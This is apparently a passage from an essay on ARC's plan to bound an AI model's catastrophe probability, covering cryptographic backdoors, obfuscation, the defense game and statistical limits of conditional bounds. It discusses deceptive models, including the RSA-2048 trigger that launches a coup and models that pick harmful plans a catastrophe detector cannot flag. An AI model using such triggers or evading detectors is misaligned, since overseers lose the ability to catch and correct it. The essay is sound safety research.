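Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in two simple kinds of model, a backdoor can be hidden even from someone who sees all the weights and the training data. One of these is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, such as finding a hidden cluster of connections in a random graph, have no efficient solution.

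Both results assume a dishonest trainer, and the second does not cover deep networks. Neither shows that an estimator would give the wrong probability. Altered applications are extremely rare among ordinary ones, so a tiny estimate would be correct. The bank is at risk because someone with the key can choose the inputs, as with the network triggered by a particular hash.

Indistinguishability obfuscation, a more general form of concealment, scrambles a program without changing what the program does. If two programs behave identically, no efficient observer can tell which one a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers have shown how to do this under well-studied assumptions, and most believe it is possible.

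In 2022, Christiano and colleagues explained that no efficient observer could distinguish an obfuscated circuit that always outputs 1 from one that outputs 0 on a single hidden input. No efficient method could then prove that the first circuit always outputs 1. Sampling would work as well as before, because it doesn't use the circuit's internal structure. Obfuscation therefore threatens the advantage that a mechanistic estimator is supposed to have over sampling.

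### A game between attacker and defender

It is easier to decide whether a particular input is a trigger than to find the trigger in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and a clean function f from some class, such as circuits of limited size.
2. Chance selects a trigger x\* from D.
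3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which.

The defender sees the full description of the function. Guessing wins half the time.

The trigger has to be random and chosen after f. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already had a backdoor, remove it, and call the result f\*. The defender could not then tell the clean function from the backdoored one.

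With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender's best strategy loses with probability proportional to dε, so the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

Suppose that d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender can run the suspect function on 200,000 random inputs and learn a new function from the results. There is about an 82% chance that f and f\* agree on all of these inputs, in which case the defender learns the new function only from clean behaviour. Its output on the suspicious input will then be wrong at most about 0.5% of the time. If this output differs from the suspect function's, the input is probably a trigger. The defender repeats the process with new samples and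 takes a majority vote.

This strategy can take exponentially long, but it is efficient for any class that has an efficient learning algorithm. Decision trees allow a much faster defence when inputs are uniformly random. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. To change the answer on only a few inputs, the attacker needs a long branch, because few inputs reach the end of one. If a tree has 1,000 branches, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing more than 30 questions. The defender can therefore count the questions the tree asks about an input and treat the input as suspicious if there are too many.

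For circuits in general, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every attacker, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

| Result | What it assumes | Whether ordinary training fits |
|---|---|---|
| Testing cannot find some backdoors | Secure digital signatures and a dishonest trainer | Only if the trainer is dishonest |
| Reading the weights cannot find some backdoors | Other hard problems, a dishonest trainer and a simple model | No, for deep networks |
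| A defender can learn a replacement function | A random trigger and, for speed, an efficient learning algorithm | No, because the trigger need not be random |
| A defender can count a decision tree's questions | A random trigger and uniformly random inputs | No |
| No efficient defence works for all circuits | One-way functions, obfuscation and an attacker who uses them | Very unlikely, though training might produce a looser kind of obfuscation |

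Christiano and colleagues use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, but neither their positive nor their negative results carry over directly. A deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model and its training, so a defence that needs random triggers might fail. Learning a replacement might also fail, because a similar learning process produced the deceptive model. Gradient descent is unlikely to reproduce the cryptographic construction that defeats every efficient defender. But researchers already find ordinary trained networks very hard to understand, so a network may be too obscure to analyse even without perfect obfuscation.

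### A trigger that no test will contain

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Matolcsi recalls an old example of Christiano's in which a model behaves well until the two primes appear in its input, then carries out a coup. The model can recognize the primes without storing them, by multiplying any two numbers in its input and checking whether the product is RSA-2048. The coup could happen once computers are powerful enough to find the primes.

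Testers can't put the primes in their tests. They could sample random primes of the right length, but would draw one of the correct primes only about once in 10³⁰⁵ tries. A perfect estimator would therefore give a probability of catastrophe of around 10⁻³⁰⁵, which is accurate for that input distribution but far too small to warn testers about the model.

The confused model described earlier had a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of causing a catastrophe by accident in 20 steps. The extra risk from the RSA-2048 trigger is far too small by comparison to distinguish from noise, so training the model to lower the estimate wouldn't help.

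A good explanation might still include the part of the network that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048, but the estimator loses this information when it averages over the inputs. If developers knew about the check, they could ask what the model would do once the check passed. But the check could use any of countless puzzles, and developers would have to know which one to ask about.

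They could also try to recognise the trigger when it arrives, as the defender does in the game. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an input if the model's behaviour looked good for a different reason than usual. ARC says that nobody has turned this into a precise conjecture and that the work is mostly on hold. Even if the method succeeded, it would catch the model only when the trigger arrived and would not provide a bound beforehand. Matolcsi says that ARC acknowledges the RSA-2048 problem and expects to need a more sophisticated kind of estimate, but he knows of no proposed solution.

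### Watching structure as it forms

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated them. It mainly proposes to watch the whole training process and record structure before anything can hide it, which it believes is necessary for any estimator that has to withstand an adversary.

The backdoor game gives some support to this reply. The attack on general circuits uses a secret key. A defender who had the key could easily recognise the trigger, and someone who watched the attacker build the circuit would have seen the key. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender knows more about how the function was produced.

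But watching training is not enough if the company can tamper with the random numbers that training starts from. To plant the backdoors that survive a full inspection of the weights, the company tampers only with these numbers and otherwise follows the agreed training algorithm exactly, on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the numbers look random to any efficient observer, even if the company reveals them, so an algorithm that followed every step of training from them would find nothing wrong.

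Developers who train their own models can prevent this attack fairly simply by generating the random numbers themselves. A customer who hires an outside company could supply the random numbers and require proof that the company used them, although producing that proof takes much more work than training. ARC's "train and explain" principle averages over random seeds, so its guarantee would not cover a dishonestly chosen seed.

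Concealment that develops during training is harder to handle. A human attacker has a readable key or program before scrambling it, but gradient descent changes the weights in many small steps, and there may never be a readable version to record. The observer would have to recognise the structure these steps produced together, and ARC does not yet have an algorithm that does this.

### Pieces that cannot conspire

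The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also suggests breaking a network into pieces that are each too simple to be deceptively aligned. A single neuron is simple enough, but ARC points out that checking neurons one at a time would fail because deception depends on how they interact, so the pieces must also be unable to coordinate.

It gives an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. One way to estimate the average is to start with a guess of zero and treat the values for different numbers as uncorrelated. Each value is simple, and if the values really are uncorrelated, they can't combine to make the estimate badly wrong.

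The hard part is showing that they are uncorrelated. For these numbers, that would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved but which mathematicians have good reasons to believe. There is no similar reason to think the parts of a trained network are uncorrelated, because training selects them for how well they work together. ARC's answer relies on the no-coincidence principle and on someone finding an explanation of how the parts are related.

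In a second example, Read found a logical formula in which every gate receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, which means no gate ever does anything unusual. Yet the formula differs from a much simpler one on exactly one input, so it contains a perfect backdoor. A defender who checked the gates for unusual activity would miss the trigger. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender could catch it by finding the right way to rewrite the formula, because one piece of the rewritten version switches on for that input and almost never otherwise.

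The requirement that pieces be simple and unable to coordinate is therefore useful for testing an existing decomposition, but it gives little help with finding one.

### Relying on mistakes

A deceptive model might reveal itself by occasionally mistaking a test for real use. ARC hopes an estimator could detect this even if it happened only once in a trillion tests. The argument works best for a model that must judge from many uncertain clues whether it is being tested. It fails for the RSA-2048 model, which only has to multiply two numbers and will almost never get the answer wrong.

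The argument also depends on the catastrophe detector. If the detector has even a small chance of recognising a harmful action, the estimate will include some of the risk. But the Alignment Research Center notes that some harmful actions may be impossible for the detector to recognise. If a model could identify these actions and caused harm only through them, its estimated risk would be the same as a harmless model's.

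False alarms could also hide the mistakes. Suppose a deceptive model gives itself away once in a trillion inputs, but the detector wrongly flags a harmless action once in a billion. The detector would then flag the deceptive model only 0.1% more often than a harmless one. An estimate would need an error smaller than that to tell them apart, whereas under ARC's argument rough estimates were supposed to be good enough. ARC has not made better detectors a priority because it thinks the search for an estimation method is more likely to fail.

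### Knowing what the model knows

ARC also argues that the estimate should account for a model's expectation of one day seeing a trigger that testers can't produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048. More generally, ARC wants to understand the likely inputs at least as well as the model does. Developers would then need to predict only those aspects of the future that the model could use against them.

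Matolcsi illustrates the standard with a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 sample prompts. If the properties are independent, all three should occur together in about eight of every trillion prompts. If they always occur together, the rate is two in 10,000, or 25 million times higher. The true rate depends on how people write prompts, which nobody could work out from the network alone. ARC holds that if the model has learned how the properties are related, the explanation should include that relationship, and that otherwise developers can accept not knowing it.

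Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it would make the estimates much less useful for ordinary accidents. A chatbot that sometimes becomes hostile probably contains no information about how often users will provoke it. An estimate based only on the information in the chatbot would then give its developers very little insight into the risk.

Matolcsi also doubts that the standard has a clear meaning. It could refer to probabilities that are somehow implicit in the weights, or to what gradient descent "knows" about them. He tried to understand this idea throughout his year at ARC and still could not explain it.

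The standard is clearer if it refers to a probability that the model uses when it plans. A scheming model might assign a 90% chance to seeing the factors within 20 years, and developers would very much want to know that. But extracting this estimate is ARC's earlier problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Matolcsi sees no reason why estimating averages over many inputs would help, because the 90% appears only when the model plans. For the RSA-2048 model, the exactly defined probability is about 10⁻³⁰⁵, but developers need the model's own estimate, which they don't know how to extract.

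## What a bound is worth when its assumptions cannot be checked

Suppose an estimator puts a large network's probability of catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁸ per use, so that a billion uses would carry only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. This estimate depends on three assumptions: that the explanation leaves out no important structure, that the detector C recognises catastrophes, and that the input distribution D resembles the inputs the model will receive in use. Developers can only partly test each assumption, so they have to allow for the chance that one is false.

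### The arithmetic of a conditional bound

Let X be the event that a catastrophe happens, and let A mean that all the assumptions behind the estimate are true. The estimator supplies P(X | A), the probability of X if A holds. Developers need to know P(X), which is

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

No probability is greater than 1, so

P(X) ≤ P(X | A) + P(not A).

If there is a 1% chance that an assumption fails, the limit on P(X) is about 1%, whether the estimate is 10⁻¹⁸ or 10⁻³⁰.

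*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the same equation to criticise scientific reports on global catastrophes. In its example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is flawed, then the probability of the catastrophe is just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. The blog post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* similarly argues that if an election model gives the incumbent a one-in-a-billion chance of losing and the incumbent loses, the model was probably wrong.

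A 1% limit applies to the whole deployment, not to each use. The uses are not independent, because a missing mechanism would affect all of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the explanation has missed something, and that the true rate of catastrophe would then be one in a million uses. The chance of a catastrophe on any single use is 1% of one in a million, or 10⁻⁸. But a billion uses at a rate of one in a million would cause about 1,000 catastrophes, so the chance of at least one is almost exactly 1%.

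### What clean tests add

Engineers who assess safety-critical software face the same difficulty. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who is confident, but not certain, that a program's failure probability is below some value y. If x is the expert's doubt, the expert can safely treat the failure probability as

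x + y − xy.

To support a failure probability of one in 1,000, for example, the expert would need 99.91% confidence that the true failure probability is below one in 10,000. An expert who is 99% confident that it is below 0.0005 can claim a failure probability of about 0.0105 before any tests, but 50 tests without a failure reduce that to 0.00057.

If we apply their method to an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ that has a 1% chance of being wrong, 10,000 clean tests lower the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe in a single use from 1% to about one in 2.7 million. The upper bound on the chance of at least one catastrophe in a billion uses stays at about 1%. This is because a model with a failure rate of one in ten million would pass all 10,000 tests 99.9% of the time, then cause about 100 catastrophes in a billion uses.

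Bishop and colleagues also require that the tests represent real use and that the testers recognise every failure. For an AI system, these are the same assumptions about D and C.

### How often careful arguments are wrong

The 1% is an illustration, because nobody has measured how often explanations of large networks leave out something important. Ord and colleagues collected evidence about other kinds of argument. They cite a statistical model of biomedical publishing suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, where people try hard to avoid mistakes, about 1–2% of drug doses are wrong.

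Their main examples come from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people worried that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that bound.

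The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. Their corrected limit on the risk was even lower, at 10⁻¹² per year. The experts who relied on the original argument had not known it was flawed, though the flaw had not hidden a danger.

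Ord and colleagues sort errors into those of theory, model and calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Omitting one harmful mechanism from an explanation would also be a model error. A heuristic estimate could also fail because the no-coincidence principle is false, which would be an error of theory, or because the estimator's code has a bug, which would be an error of calculation.

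### Does doubt always make the risk higher?

A flaw in an argument might mean the risk is lower than estimated. Ord and colleagues answer that when an estimate is already tiny, almost any other value is higher.

A comment on *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* disputes this for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. The theory that predicts microscopic black holes also predicts that they evaporate quickly. Rejecting the theory removes the reason to expect these black holes as well as the reason to think they are harmless, so P(X | not A) could be extremely small.

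This reply works well for black holes but less well for neural networks. The reasons to worry about a deceptive model come from how developers train it and what it can do, so they remain even if the explanation turns out to be wrong.

Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid every action, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil, for example, won't destroy the world. They say no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. They also accept that their argument might be flawed, but even with a 90% chance that it is, the estimate in their example would rise from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁷.

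Independent arguments can reduce the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. Giddings and Mangano's safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments, so that a later one would still apply if an earlier one failed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Three independent arguments could support that figure by themselves only if each had about a 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of failing.

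An AI developer could combine a heuristic estimate with red-team tests and monitoring after release. But if all three use the same detector, they would all miss any harmful action it cannot recognise.

### Checking each assumption

| Assumption | What developers can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation leaves out no important structure | Whether it predicts common behaviour correctly | A rare mechanism may have no effect on common behaviour |
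| C recognises catastrophes | How many known harmful plans C flags | The model may choose a kind of plan that C never flags |
| D resembles real use | Whether D matches the inputs that users have sent so far | Future inputs may differ, and attackers may choose theirs |

The stopping test of surprise accounting can sometimes show that an explanation is incomplete, but it can't show that one is complete.

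The Alignment Research Center does not yet know how to build a detector with the properties it wants. Its default design uses a weaker, trusted model that questions M about each part of a suggested action and looks for inconsistencies in the answers. The weaker model can also run experiments to test M's claims and flag any part of the action it does not understand. Flagging these parts catches more harmful plans but also causes more false alarms.

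C could still be useful if it missed most catastrophes. If it recognises a random 1 in 1,000, a true rate of 10⁻¹² produces an estimate of 10⁻¹⁵, which developers can correct by multiplying by 1,000. They could measure C's success rate on harmful plans written by a red team. The correction fails if M deliberately chooses plans that C misses, because the success rate on the red team's plans would not apply to M's.

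To deal with this, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to add mechanistic anomaly detection, a method it has not yet defined for flagging behaviour that looks good for an unusual reason. Developers would then train M to avoid triggering either C or the anomaly detector. ARC wants C to be good enough that M could fool it only by deliberately working out how, since the anomaly detector might flag that reasoning.

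### When the inputs change

Suppose one in a billion inputs in D is a dangerous kind of request, and the model responds to such requests with a catastrophic action 1% of the time. The correct estimate for D is 10⁻¹¹, or 0.01 expected catastrophes in a billion uses. If a new product or a political crisis raises the frequency of these requests to one in 1,000 inputs, the rate rises to 10⁻⁵. A billion uses would then cause about 10,000 catastrophes, even though the network is the same and the original estimate was correct for D.

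Developers could allow for modest differences between D and real use. If no input is more than k times as likely in real use as it is under D, the real rate is at most k times the rate under D. But k can be enormous for long inputs. If each word of a 100-word prompt is twice as likely in real use, given the words before it, the whole prompt is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely. Multiplying an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ by 10³⁰ gives no useful limit.

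ARC has considered adding noise to the training inputs to make D broader. With enough noise, D would include every possible input and therefore every catastrophic one. But most of its inputs would be nonsense, and a low rate of catastrophe on nonsense is weak evidence that the rate is low on realistic requests.

D can also be wrong when nothing changes over time. In Matolcsi's example, three harmful prompt properties (extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind) each appeared in two of 10,000 samples. Treating the properties as independent gives a rate of eight in a trillion for all three together. But suppose that one in 100 extremely untrue prompts also has the other two properties. The true rate is then two in a million, 250,000 times higher, and there is still a 98% chance that none of the 10,000 samples has all three.

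That correlation is in the prompts, not the network, so developers would have to collect more prompts to find it. A billion prompts would include about 2,000 with all three properties. But Matolcsi points out that the relevant properties of a real network would not have convenient names like "unkind". Developers might have to run much of the network on each prompt to recognise them, which could take almost as much computation as sampling the network's behaviour directly.

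### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptography also depends on assumptions that nobody has proved, and people trust it with their money and secrets. A typical security proof shows that anyone who could break a system could also solve a mathematical problem, such as factoring a large number. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but cryptographers assume it is because many capable people have spent decades looking for a fast method without publishing one. This kind of trust is sometimes misplaced. The hash function MD5 was widely used before researchers published a way to break it in 2004.

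Heuristic estimates are similarly conditional, because they assume that nobody has missed an important pattern. Rejecting them only because that assumption is unproved would also mean rejecting online banking, since its encryption relies on unproved assumptions too.

But cryptographers have much better evidence for their assumptions. Factoring is a single public problem that anyone can study for as long as they like, whereas each new network would need its own explanation, perhaps a trillion numbers long, and its developer might want to release it within months. Anyone can also check a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors together, but a mechanism missing from an explanation might go unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe. And when researchers break a cryptographic system, its users can usually switch to another one.

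Cryptographers have theorems showing that anyone who could break a system could also solve a problem assumed to be hard. ARC has no comparable theorem showing that every large error in an estimate comes from a stated assumption failing. The assumptions behind cryptography also count against ARC's plan in one respect, because if they hold, an adversary could use cryptography to hide structure from an estimator.

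The comparison would be stronger if developers all explained their networks with the same public procedure. Researchers could attack the procedure for years, and the record of those attacks could serve as evidence about each new network. ARC's "train and explain" principle would support this kind of trust because its guarantee covers the procedure, not each separate explanation. The record would be less relevant to a network with a new architecture or one much larger than any researchers had attacked.

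### What success at 10⁻⁵ shows about 10⁻¹²

Ord and colleagues recommend testing risk estimates against smaller, more common disasters. For a neural network, developers could compare the estimator's probabilities with sampled frequencies for events common enough to sample. Wu and Hilton did this for events as rare as one in a billion, but only on small models. For a large model, most of the events developers could check might have probabilities around one in 100,000.

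If the estimator passes 1,000 such comparisons without a serious error, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on its rate of serious errors. If P(not A) is set to 0.3%, the limit on the chance of a catastrophe cannot be lower than 0.3%, however small the estimate is. A limit of one in a million would require about three million successful comparisons. Even then, developers would have to assume that the catastrophe is no harder to estimate than the events in those comparisons.

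That assumption can easily be false. Suppose twelve conditions each hold for one input in ten and are independent, except that one rare feature, active on one input in a billion, makes all twelve hold. An estimator that does not account for this feature gives a probability of 10⁻⁵ that five particular conditions hold together. The true probability is only 0.01% higher, so the estimator passes the test. But its estimate for all twelve is 10⁻¹², while the true probability is about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times higher.

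Testers would need about 10¹³ runs to detect the 0.01% discrepancy in the common event. If they looked for the rare event instead, three billion runs would probably be enough to see it. A good record at probabilities of 10⁻⁵ can rule out many bugs and common oversights, but it is very weak evidence about causes that matter only at 10⁻¹².

### Planted mechanisms and open contests

Researchers can test estimates of much smaller probabilities if they plant the rare behaviour themselves. One team could train a network to misbehave only when three independent conditions hold, each of which is true of one input in 10,000. The team would know that the probability is about 10⁻¹², and could confirm the misbehaviour by constructing inputs that meet all three conditions. A second team that has not seen the conditions would then apply the estimator. If the estimator returned 10⁻³⁰, it would have missed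 the mechanism.

This is much better evidence about rare events than a track record at probabilities of 10⁻⁵. But it covers only the kinds of mechanism researchers think to plant. Training may produce more tangled ones, as it did in the 432-parameter network ARC could not fully explain.

Open contests, such as the White-Box Estimation Challenge, bring in people who may have different ideas from a method's inventors. But that challenge scores entries by their average accuracy on random networks, so contestants have no reason to look for networks whose risks an estimator would understate.

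A contest modelled on cryptography would reward that search. Contestants would win by submitting a trained network and an input distribution for which the estimate was far too low. Ord and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a "blue" team assesses a risk and a "red" team tries to demonstrate one. Years of failed attacks would be meaningful evidence that the estimate is reliable, though a highly capable model might still find a weakness that human attackers had missed.

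### Using the estimate as a certificate

How much these doubts matter depends on how developers want to use the estimate. The most demanding use is as a certificate, an absolute claim such as "this model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe". If a failed assumption could make catastrophe likely, the chance of such a failure must also be below one in a million.

Ord and colleagues apply this to an accident that would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. To keep the expected number of deaths below 1,000, the risk from a flawed safety argument would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw could be at most 0.15%. They doubt anyone could justify such a low figure without a substantial further argument.

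Regulators have struggled to agree on much less ambitious numbers. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The original requirement allowed its software-based protection system to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware protection system. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and extensive testing later supported it.

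Some aircraft systems are supposed to fail less than once in 10⁹ hours, and some railway signalling systems less than once in 10¹² hours. Bishop and colleagues suggest that nobody may ever be able to justify high confidence in such figures. An AI developer could follow the example of Sizewell B and lower the reliability that the estimate has to support, by adding safeguards that do not rely on the same explanation, detector or input distribution.

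A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. ARC has not produced a mechanistic estimator that works on trained language models, so no developer could have based a safety case on such an estimator in 2025 or 2026.

### Comparing models

A developer choosing between two models only needs to know which is safer, and some errors do not affect the answer. If C misses 999 out of every 1,000 catastrophes from both models, both estimates are a thousand times too low, but their order is still correct. ARC hopes to use comparisons like this to distinguish deceptive models from benign ones. An error that affects only one model is more serious. If the explanation of a deceptive model leaves out the mechanism that makes it deceptive, the model may look as safe as a benign one.

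Choosing from many models makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose a developer has 100 models that each cause a catastrophe once in a million uses. For each model, the estimator has a 1% chance of missing the harmful mechanism and returning 10⁻¹² instead. The chance of at least one such error is then 63%. If one occurs, the developer will choose a model with a false estimate and believe it is a million times safer than it is.

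### Training on the estimate

Training on the estimate selects for errors much more strongly than choosing among 100 models does. Matolcsi describes this use as trying to lower the estimate without necessarily believing that it is the real probability of catastrophe. D does not have to resemble real use, because an attacker chooses it to maximize the estimate.

Matolcsi finds the idea promising and thinks research with far simpler tools than ARC's could be fairly useful. It might improve on ordinary adversarial training even if it never produced a meaningful bound. But he doubts the attacker's task is feasible. The attacker would have to describe a complicated distribution in which every input is realistic, and predict that the model might misbehave somewhere in it without being able to point to a particular input.

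Training could also lower the estimate without making the model safer. Suppose a harmful action depends on one internal check that passes once in a million inputs. Training might replace it with ten checks that share one cause. An estimate that treats the checks as independent would then fall from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶⁰, but the action would be just as likely. Training on the estimate rewards any harmful structure that the explanation leaves out, so errors that would be very unlikely in a network trained for other purposes could become common.

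The Alignment Research Center recognises that its plan needs an estimator that is robust to this kind of pressure, because it intends to train the model until the estimated risk is acceptably small. A low final estimate would be weak evidence of safety unless the estimator was robust, because training pushes the estimate down whether or not it is accurate. Developers could keep a second estimator out of training and use it only for a final check, which would help if the two estimators tended to make different mistakes. But if developers kept retraining the model until the second estimate was also low, they would be selecting for errors in both estimators.
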